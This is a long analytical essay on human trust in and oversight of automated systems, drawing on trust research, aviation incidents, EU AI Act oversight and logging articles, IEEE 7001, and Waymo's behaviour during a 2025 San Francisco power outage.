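Bonnie Muir based her account of trust in machines on research into close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. They thought that people first trust a partner because the partner's behaviour is predictable, then because they see the partner as a dependable person, and finally out of faith that the partner will still care for them in new situations. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir adapted these three terms to machines. Predictability is how consistent the machine's actions seem in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations for which the operator has no evidence yet.

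Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. But when Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See suggest this was because operators had read what the machine was for before they had seen it do much. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their recent work had failed to replicate the original finding, and called for further attempts.

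Dependability may have predicted trust well partly because of how the questionnaire measured it. Operators were asked how much they could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to asking how much they trusted it. At some stages, the answers about predictability and dependability were also so strongly correlated that the analysis could not separate them well. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much predictability contributes to trust.

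Lee and See's own account has no fixed order. In it, trust rests on three kinds of information:

| Basis of trust | What the user knows about | Example for a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does and has done | It has always stopped at the right floor |
| Process | How it works, and whether that suits the task | A brake grips the rails if the cable breaks |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | It is meant for people, not only freight |

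Predictability belongs mainly under performance, alongside reliability and ability. Traceability belongs under process, since Lee and See expect operators to trust a machine if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem able to do the job. Because both conditions matter, tracing a machine's workings can justify less trust as well as more. For example, a passenger who learns how a lift works and finds that it has no emergency brake should trust it less. Muir's account does not treat traceability separately.

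### Experiments on predictable and unpredictable errors

If predictability itself matters for trust, people should trust a machine more when its errors follow a pattern, even if it makes just as many. Few experiments have tested this, and the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still says that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

Lee and See report from the early pasteurisation experiments that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. Jieun Lee's replication tested this with twelve male students, who completed at least eight training sessions before the experiment. They had to pasteurise as much milk as possible and could run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10% too much, or an amount that varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of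 2%. The display showed the pump's flow correctly, 10% too high, or with a random error. Three students let the plant crash and were left out, so the results come from nine people. Their average trust in the pump, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows:

| | Correct display | Display 10% too high | Randomly wrong display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pump | 83.8 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Pump delivers 10% too much | 80.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
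| Pump varies randomly | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.4 |

The type of pump error had no significant effect on trust. People trusted the randomly varying pump about as much as the exact one, and the constantly wrong pump slightly less. This slight difference is the opposite of the earlier finding, but the two errors were not equal in size. A random error with a standard deviation of 2% has an average size of about 1.6%, so the constant error was about six times as large. People also pasteurised less of the milk with the constant error (90.8%) than with the random one (95.1%).

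Trust was significantly lower with the randomly wrong display than with the correct one (74.9 against 83.0). With the display that was always 10% too high, trust was in between. An operator can learn to subtract a constant error, but a random error makes it harder to check anything the pump does. With nine people, the experiment could only have detected fairly large effects.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, studied reliance instead of ratings. Online workers watched objects on a virtual assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the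 time on objects of that kind. Workers could not judge the objects on their own, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

Workers earned more when Marvin failed under one simple condition, such as whenever the object was both red and square, than when it failed under either of two such conditions. They learned more slowly when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that met the condition. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of all others, they hardly learned at all, and only about half chose the better action even towards the end. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different results for the person and machine together.

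Two details weaken the evidence somewhat. The researchers removed the worst-performing quarter of the workers to exclude people who weren't trying, but this may also have excluded people who tried and failed to learn. In the hardest version, accepting Marvin's judgement on the safer objects earned only about one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who hesitated there lost very little.

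Knowing a failure pattern can also help people work around it. For *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted faults in AI players of a combat game. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one. Bansal and colleagues' earlier work found that an update could make an AI more accurate and still lower the team's performance, if it introduced errors where users had learned to trust the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore argues that updates should stay compatible with users' expectations.

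The experiment by Anthis and colleagues controlled the error rate more strictly than the others. Their diagram tool failed either on easy diagrams or on hard ones, at the same rate, and people bid about the same to use it in both cases. But failures on easy diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI in general was to them slightly more than failures on hard ones, a difference that was only just significant. If the difference is real, unexpected failures affected people's attitude to AI but not their reliance on the tool. However, both patterns of failure were easy to spot, so the experiment mainly varied whether failures matched people's prior expectations, and much less whether people could predict the next failure.

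Together, these results give fairly good evidence that people rely on a machine more successfully when its errors follow a simple pattern. There is much less evidence that they also trust it more.

### After an unexpected failure

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured trust from moment to moment and found that failures change it more than successes do. In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. People may react this strongly partly because some people expect automation to be perfect, an idea discussed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

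Trust also takes time to change. Lee and See describe the change with a first-order differential equation, which means that the effect of a fault fades exponentially:

remaining loss of trust = initial loss × e^(−time / time constant)

For example, if a fault lowers trust by 20 points and the time constant is three days, trust is still about 7 points below its earlier level after three days and about 3 points below after six. In one experiment, an equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. The equation assumes that the fault has ended. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Trust can then recover even though the machine has not improved.

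Users need evidence to regain trust in a machine, and they may get none once they stop using it. An operator who has switched a pump to manual can't see how well the automatic control would have done. Lee and See think this may be why trust does not always recover fully when a machine improves. First impressions can also keep trust from adjusting. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected trust, but trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even though participants received immediate feedback on their own performance.

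Designers have tried to restore trust faster with apologies, explanations and promises. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot was 65.3 before people had worked with it and 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully. Trust fell to 57.0 when the robot failed, then rose to 65.6 after it apologised and showed a sad face, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In a second task, 38% of the loss was recovered after the apology. Some of this recovery might have happened without an apology, since trust can recover with time.

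Other results are mixed. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (November 2026) describes an apology combined with an explanation as one of the most effective ways to repair trust. But a robot that promises to do better and then fails again loses more trust than one that says nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. It also cites evidence in favour of apologies in which the robot takes the blame, whereas *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes worked best.

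Most of these studies focus more on how to restore trust than on whether the robot deserves it. Apologising for dropping a box does not make a robot less likely to drop the next one. If people trusted the robot about the right amount after the failure, an apology that raises their trust makes it less calibrated. An explanation is more useful if it identifies when the failure will recur, because users can then trust the robot less in those situations and as much as before in others. Experience can also help people calibrate their trust. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI whose stated confidence did not match its accuracy.

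### Is predictability necessary?

People often trust those whose actions they can't predict. A patient who could predict a specialist's diagnosis would not need the specialist, and a chess player asks an engine for advice because its moves are better than any the player would have thought of. Lee and See's definition implies that trust requires some uncertainty. Someone who could predict everything a machine would do could decide whether to use it without trusting it. In their view, trust guides how much people rely on a machine when understanding it completely is impractical.

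However, Lee and See cite research that found surprises can undermine trust even when a machine performs well. The patient also does predict the specialist in a sense. They expect the diagnosis to be right more often than their own guess, the specialist to say when a case is too difficult, and the treatment to aim at their health. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. If patients had no grounds for any such expectation, their trust would be a gamble.

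Both sides are right about different levels of detail. Justified trust requires good grounds to expect that the results will serve the user's goals and that any harm will stay within limits the user accepts, but it doesn't require the user to predict the machine's individual actions. The grounds can come from a record of past results, tests by other people, or an understanding of how the machine works. For a chess engine, the record is enough. A record is a less reliable guide when the task changes, and someone who has only a record may not notice the change.

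### Is it sufficient?

A predictable system can still be untrustworthy. A smoke alarm that never sounds is perfectly predictable, but its owner should replace it because it won't warn of a fire. A shopping assistant that always recommends the seller's own brand is also predictable. It may be very good at its job, but that job is not to find the customer the best product. In Lee and See's terms, the alarm's failure is one of performance and the assistant's is one of purpose.

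The difficult cases are machines with faults that users can correct for. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator who wants 100 litres can easily compensate by setting it to 91. Lee and See cite a finding that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. The pump seems to deserve reliance from someone who knows about the error and can correct for it in time, and much less from anyone else. Nobody can correct for the silent smoke alarm's fault by adjusting a setting, even if they know about it.

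Predictability therefore helps people trust a machine the right amount, which may be very little. Feeling able to predict a machine is an even weaker basis for trust than actually being able to. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews, people who trusted the program more made worse predictions, after controlling for how predictable they found it.

### When nothing goes wrong for a long time

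Even a drop in surprises that reflects a real improvement may cause a problem, because users may become complacent and miss the rare failure.

Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its user catches 95 of the failures, leaving five that do harm. The manufacturer improves it so that it fails only ten times a year, but the user now watches less and catches only four, so six do harm. Each failure is now more likely to do harm because the user catches a smaller share of them, but the total would still have fallen if the user had caught more than half.

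Lee and See describe studies by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which people who had other tasks to do often missed failures of highly reliable automation. In an earlier experiment, people whose only task was monitoring had caught nearly all failures. To check whether inexperience or unrealistically frequent failures explained the misses, researchers repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and with rare failures, and got the same results. In another study, people who took over the task by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more.

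The evidence that excessive trust is to blame is weaker. People have limited attention, and Neville Moray, Muir's co-author, argued that checking a reliable machine less often may be the best use of it. If a check prevents a loss of $1,000 but the machine fails only once in 10,000 checks, each check is worth ten cents on average, and the user's time may be worth more. On this view, a missed failure doesn't prove that the user was careless. People's general tendency to trust automation is also a poor predictor of who will miss failures. In a 1993 study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The 59% of surprised Dutch pilots who kept trusting the system may also have had good reason to.

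Moray's argument works only if users know roughly how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure would do. Users may infer too much from a period without failures. After 300 trips without one, the rule of thumb from the tomato sorter (three divided by the number of tests) still allows a failure rate of up to 1%. The best amount of checking for a busy pilot may also be too little for the passengers. Whatever the explanation, the experiments show that attention falls when people have other work to do, so designers can't assume that the user of a reliable machine will catch its failures.

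### Which surprises should lower trust

A surprise should lower trust when it shows that the machine's abilities or goals are worse than the user believed. An unexpected way of reaching the intended result should not lower trust by itself. If a delivery robot arrives on time by a street its owner didn't know, the owner has only learned about the streets. But the owner should trust the robot less if it arrives on time by driving across a playground, because they had assumed that avoiding children was part of the task.

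Bansal and colleagues describe a worker who learned about Marvin's limits through such surprises. Marvin failed on all small circles. After losing money on a small red one, the worker began rejecting Marvin's judgement on small red circles, but still accepted it on small blue ones and lost money several more times. The worker eventually realised that colour didn't matter, then distrusted Marvin on all small circles and trusted it on everything else. Each loss was a good reason to trust Marvin less on some objects, but not to stop trusting it altogether.

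A failure that the user already allowed for, by contrast, should leave their trust about where it was. Someone who knows from long experience that a program fails at random on one run in twenty will be somewhat surprised by a failure today (a surprisal of 4.3 bits), but will learn almost nothing new about the program. Several failures in a row would be a good reason to doubt the one-in-twenty figure.

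Some surprises should raise trust. A driver who expected the car to fail to detect a cyclist at dusk, and sees it slow down in time, had underestimated it. But one success is weak evidence, particularly if the car may have succeeded by chance.

Users often can't tell at once what a surprise has revealed. The MD-88 captain thought the altitude limit had failed to arm, but actually had reason to trust the autopilot less near the target altitude, not at the start of a climb. Tracing the event backwards would have shown this.

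## What oversight needs from prediction and records

The MD-88 captain had misunderstood the autopilot but still levelled the aircraft off within seconds by watching the altitude and pressing a button. This counts against the fourth premise of the argument from tracing to oversight, that oversight works only as far as the overseer can predict the machine.

Scharre's 2016 report allows for such cases by setting two conditions for effective control. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave in the environment where they use it, including when it will fail, and must be able to correct it when it does. Prediction helps the operator keep the system out of situations it can't handle, and correction limits the harm when a prediction is wrong.

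Control in this sense depends on what the operator intended, so Scharre lost control of his thermostat even though it worked as designed. He writes in his report that a thermostat is under human supervision while its owner is watching it on a phone and can change it from there. He could presumably have regained control online if he had thought to check it.

### How much damage a failure can do

Damage potential is the harm a failing machine can do before someone corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure goes uncorrected. The hazard depends partly on the surroundings, since a self-driving car can do far more harm on a crowded street than on a closed track.

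The time an overseer has to intervene depends largely on their role. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless the person intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene until it has finished.

If every action after the failure is wrong and each does the same harm, the calculation is simple:

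damage potential = harm per action × actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose a machine in a food factory labels two jars a second, and a fault makes it leave out the nut warning. The overseer takes 30 seconds to notice and another 15 to stop the machine. By then, 90 jars have gone through without the warning. If the fault had only made the logo crooked, just as many jars would be affected, but the harm would be slight.

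| Arrangement | Jars without a warning |
|---|---|
| As described | 90 |
| The machine runs at half speed | 45 |
| The overseer notices after 10 seconds | 50 |
| Stopping takes 5 seconds | 70 |
| The machine pauses for inspection after every 40 jars | At most 40, if the overseer spots the fault at the pause |

The pause works like a limit that Scharre, writing about weapons, calls magazine depth. A weapon cannot fire more ammunition than it carries, however long its operator takes to react. Having the overseer approve every jar would reduce the damage further, but nobody can inspect two jars a second. Taking five seconds per jar would slow the line to a tenth of its speed, and approving jars without really looking at them would be worthless.

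Stopping the machine does not always end the harm, and harm does not always grow steadily. Workers can relabel jars that are still in the warehouse, so holding each batch for an hour before shipping could prevent most of the damage even if nobody noticed the fault any sooner. Stopping a program quickly won't help if its first action deletes the only copy of a file, because that action does all the harm.

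Scharre also points out that identical machines are likely to share the same flaw. If twenty factories run the same labelling software and the fault appears in all of them at once, 1,800 jars go out without a warning. An overseer who sees only one production line would greatly underestimate the possible damage.

A person on the loop may make little difference if the machine is too fast. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" for an inattentive person in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic. The same wheel might be useful to an attentive person in a slow car, who might not prevent the first collision but could keep the car from hitting more people.

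### Predicting actions or predicting limits

Scharre's first condition could mean that the operator must predict each action, or only the limits the machine will stay within. His wording, "accurately predict the autonomous system's behavior", suggests each action. But he says the purpose of predicting is to use the system only where it will perform appropriately, and for that the operator mainly needs to know its limits.

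Scharre notes that people often delegate a task so that the machine can respond to situations nobody foresaw. This is another reason to set limits on a machine's behaviour rather than try to predict its every action. An overseer who insisted on predicting every turn and stop would have to reject any car that could drive itself through a city.

The owner of a robot lawnmower needs to know that the mower stays on the lawn and that its blades stop when someone lifts it, but not what path it takes across the grass. Knowing these limits is enough only if anything the mower might do within them is acceptable. If a child has left shoes on the grass, the mower can destroy them without leaving the lawn, so the owner has to clear the lawn first or buy a mower that avoids obstacles.

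The edge of the lawn limits what the machine does. The machine also works properly only within a range of conditions, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call its "competence envelope" in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They point out that an ordinary home thermostat is not designed to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. An overseer who knows these conditions also knows when to pay attention. The rail signallers knew when to take over from their route-setting system, whether or not they could have predicted the route it would set for each train.

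### Limits that nobody can test completely

A system's limits are hard to find. Scharre cites estimates that commercial software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers.

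Besides containing errors, software can interact with its environment in unexpected ways. Scharre describes how the computers on eight F-22 fighters all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. An overseer can therefore know exactly what conditions a machine will meet without knowing that it can't handle one of them.

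More testing helps, but very slowly. By the rule of thumb used for the tomato sorter, engineers need three million trips without a failure to be 95% confident that a vehicle fails less than once in a million trips, but the result holds only for conditions like those on the test trips.

Engineers can also impose a limit instead of trying to discover one. A speed governor that cuts the power above 20 kilometres per hour may be simple enough to test thoroughly, even if the software that steers the vehicle is not. The overseer can then predict the vehicle's top speed without understanding how it steers. A governor can enforce only what it can measure, so this method works for speed but not for a quality such as considerate driving.

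Imposed limits can also waste a machine's abilities. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have been so costly. The rovers could have done more by themselves, but loosening the limits would have required more confidence in how they would behave.

### What can take the place of prediction

Designers of human–machine teams often ask for observability and directability as well as predictability. A machine is observable if people can see what it is doing and what state it is in, and directable if they can redirect or stop it. More of one of these properties can partly make up for less of another.

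The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can't predict its path, but can watch it and lift it away from a cable. The owner of a garden sprinkler on a fixed timer doesn't need to watch it, because they know when it will run. With a distant spacecraft, signals to and from Earth take too long for people to deal with urgent problems. Bradshaw and colleagues explain that NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run without human involvement for this reason. Engineers on the ground have to rely much more on what they predicted before launch and the limits they built in.

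*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents 14 heuristics drawn from a review of 120 articles. Several are about displays, which should let users predict with reasonable accuracy what the automation will do next, show the current mode and what will change it, and explain which circumstances make the system fail.

They also want displays to show where the machine's model of the world is wrong, since the machine can't reliably detect this itself. If mud covers a self-driving car's sensors, the software may interpret a clear road as full of obstacles. A person who can see both the road and the software's interpretation of it has a good chance of spotting the error.

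The evidence for the heuristics is thin. Eight practitioners used a first version to evaluate five designs, and 13 others used a revised version to rate two technologies each. Jalaeian and colleagues improved the wording in response but acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the heuristics work in practice.

Watching a machine can replace predicting it only if the overseer has time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes unacceptable. A forty-five-second response is fast enough if the jars stay in the warehouse for an hour, but far too slow for a car on a highway. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly say that people need both the ability and the time to intervene. The overseer must also keep watching, but people with other work often don't when the machine rarely fails.

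Even with enough time, an overseer needs some idea of what the machine should be doing. A worker who does not know that the jars need a nut warning could watch them all day without noticing the fault. The overseer must also be able to predict what an intervention will do. On the 737 MAX, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser when the autopilot was moving it, but not when MCAS was.

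Scharre's account of Air France Flight 447 shows that neither quick detection nor full control is enough to prevent an accident. In June 2009 the aircraft's airspeed indicators froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. Eleven seconds later, while the aircraft was still flying normally, the pilots identified the loss of the indicators. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and opaque automation.

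Jalaeian and colleagues advise that users must always be able to take full control. The pilots of Flight 447 had more control than they could use well, so users also need to understand the machine well enough to run it.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that an overseer must predict a machine's actions. Someone who can see clearly what a slow machine is doing and undo its mistakes may oversee it well while predicting very little. But they still need to recognise a failure and know what their intervention will do.

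### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These include programs for certain sensitive uses, such as judging loan applications, and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as lifts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts the system on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 12 deals with records, Article 13 with information for deployers, and Article 14 with human oversight.

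None of the three articles applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but that July it postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the loan program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The postponement did not change the articles' wording.

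Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has sold one unit of a model when the rules start to apply, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union also moved machinery to separate rules, which must provide a similar level of protection. Aviation has its own rules, so these articles will not apply directly to cockpits, where researchers gathered much of the evidence on automation surprise.

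Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to ensure a level of "traceability" appropriate to their purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. This is traceability in the auditor's sense. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must show at least:

- when each use began and ended
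- which database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- who checked the result

*Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The logs do not have to show why the system matched one face with another.

Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate or create risks, and which changes to the system the providers have planned. Where applicable, providers must also include information that helps deployers interpret the system's output and logs.

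Article 14 covers both of Scharre's conditions. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to detect "unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to override the system's output or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A labelling machine can just stop, but many machines, such as aircraft, cannot always stop safely. The article requires these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot to judgement.

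In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. He says overseers do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. The Act requires overseers to understand the system, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not say how to check that either requirement is met. A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the EU loosened in 2026, explicitly does not require individuals to reach any particular level.

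The 2026 regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, but none of these articles requires anyone to measure how well overseers can predict a system. The accuracy figures are not a substitute, because overseers cannot use them to work out when to expect errors.

### What IEEE 7001 measures

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001, that comes closer to measuring something about the user's side. It sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, from care robots to chatbots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each of the five groups that Alan Winfield had listed earlier. The same robot could therefore score 4 for accident investigators and 1 for its users.

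For each level, an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has a certain property. Level 1 is roughly what people could already expect of a well-designed system, and some higher levels need solutions that researchers were still working on in 2021. The properties differ between groups:

- Safety certifiers need at least documents showing how the designers tested the system. At higher levels, they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests.
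- Bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and, at higher levels, what data it collects about them.
- Accident investigators need details of what happened before the accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.

A care robot that can explain what it has just done helps its user trace that action back to its cause. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a more advanced robot could also answer "what would you do if I fell down?", which would help the user predict its behaviour. However, IEEE's general principle for the standard concerns only past behaviour. Under it, people should always be able to understand why and how the system behaved as it did.

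The level shows what the robot can explain, which may differ from what the user has understood. To measure predictability, an assessor would have to ask users what the robot will do if someone falls, then stage a fall with a dummy and compare their answers with what the robot does. Under the draft, the assessor checks only whether the required property is present.

| Rule | Requires records? | Requires understanding? | Requires measured predictability? |
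|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Article 13 | Only an explanation of how to use them | Requires information to support it | No, but requires accuracy figures |
| Article 14 | No | Yes, the system must enable it | No |
| Article 26 | Yes, for at least six months | Yes, through competent and trained overseers | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Yes, for investigators | Requires explanations to support it | No, but sets levels of transparency |

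Requiring providers to measure predictability would be feasible. A provider could show trained overseers 40 recorded situations, ten of which ended in failure, ask them to predict which ones failed, and then report the share of failures they foresaw and the number of false alarms. This would test whether overseers know the system's limits without asking them to predict every action. Someone independent would need to select the situations, because a provider could make its system look good by choosing easy ones. The results would apply only to people with similar training.

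### Records for blame, records for prediction

People often read logs only after something has gone wrong, when the main question may be who was at fault. One could therefore object that logs serve blame more than control. The rules give this objection some support, since the logs for face recognition must identify the people who checked a match but need not explain the match. Lawyers are one of the five groups in IEEE 7001, and Winfield and colleagues list accountability among the main reasons for transparency.

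Logs can also make blame less fair. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that overloaded people will be held responsible for "automated actions they cannot possibly control". A log from the food factory would prove that the overseer was on duty while 90 jars went by, but not that anyone else would have noticed sooner.

But records of past surprises can improve later predictions, which helps with control before the next failure. Winfield and colleagues say air accident investigation has contributed to commercial flying's outstanding safety record. Pilots' own reports help too. Most surprises in Trippe and Mauro's sample came during arrival and approach. A crew that knows this can watch the automation most closely in those phases, even though they still can't predict what it will do next.

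Suppose the labelling machines in all twenty factories failed 40 times last year, and the logs show that 30 of the failures began within a minute of someone changing the roll of labels. Workers change the roll ten times in an eight-hour shift. An overseer who watches closely for one minute after each change uses about 2% of the shift and will be watching when three-quarters of the failures begin. If watching closely reduces the time to notice a failure from 30 seconds to five, the failure affects 40 jars instead of 90.

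Shared flaws are useful here, because the other nineteen factories can learn from one factory's failure. In the EU, deployers who identify a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. These reports help the other factories only if someone analyses them and passes the warning on to the people who watch the machines.

The prediction also depends on what the logs contain. If they do not record roll changes, nobody will find the pattern. If the manufacturer updates the software, the pattern may disappear or change. Logs also reveal little about conditions in which the machine has never operated, as with the F-22s before they reached the date line. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, recorders in driverless cars that had been in accidents showed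 what went wrong but not why.

An ordinary log also leaves out what the user expected. Scharre's thermostat would have logged a normal switch to its "away" setting, with no sign that the switch surprised the user. Logging every time someone overrides or stops a machine would reveal some surprises, but not those that nobody noticed or corrected. A short note from the user, such as "expected it to stay at 70", would be more useful.

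People are less likely to write notes about what surprised them if their employer might use the notes as evidence of incompetence, so using records to assign blame can make them less useful for prediction. Keeping these notes separate from records of what the system did may help. In aviation, flight recorders capture what the aircraft did, while pilots describe what surprised them in separate reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

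## Assessing four systems: robotaxis, medical devices, trading software and AI agents

Aviation is unusual in collecting reports of surprises that did no harm. Elsewhere it can be hard to find out even how often a machine surprises people, let alone whether they could have predicted it. The research on prediction, tracing, surprise and oversight suggests six questions to ask about any automated system:

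1. Who has to predict what it will do?
2. In how much detail, and how far ahead?
3. How well do they predict it when someone tests them?
4. Who can trace its actions, before or after they happen?
5. How often does it surprise people, and who records the surprises?
6. How much harm can it do before someone corrects it?

This list combines measures from separate lines of research and is not an existing standard. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) offers a fuller framework for robotaxis. It covers causes of failure in regulation and management as well as in the technology, and it treats other road users and the emergency services as part of the system. The six questions cover less, but they also apply to an insulin pump or a trading program.

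### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

A robotaxi passenger mainly needs to be confident of arriving safely. People outside the car need to predict in more detail what it will do in the next few seconds or minutes. A driver at a crossing has to judge whether the robotaxi will go first, and a fire crew whether it will get out of the way. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) includes the category "unpredictable operations near response zone".

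On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's rule is that its cars treat a crossing with dark lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop when they are unsure.

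Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars got through the affected intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and the answers slowed. Some cars stayed at the intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

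Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. But they could fail suddenly in a larger one, even with each car following the same rule as before. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes.

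Someone on the street who knew the four-way-stop rule would have correctly predicted what most of the cars did. The other cars' next moves depended on a queue that nobody on the street could see. As with Degani's cruise control, predicting the machine's behavior required knowing its current state as well as how it worked.

Waymo's design also depended on a person responding in time, which had caused trouble in automated driving before. Burton and colleagues analyse the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid a collision, but did not brake, because its designers had assumed that an attentive safety driver would take over. The driver was looking at a phone. Waymo's remote workers were presumably paying attention, but there were too few of them for the number of requests.

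### Counting the stops and the surprises

Waymo and the city counted different things. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help, but in more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops did not happen at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary congestion.

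*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. A stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a bus or tram by 41. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

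Neither count measures how often the cars surprised people. Waymo's count includes stops that nobody noticed. The city's includes only incidents that someone reported with a location, and it treats several calls about the same car as one incident. The agency says it expects that many incidents went unrecorded because its staff put their work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, while the city's records show at least four.

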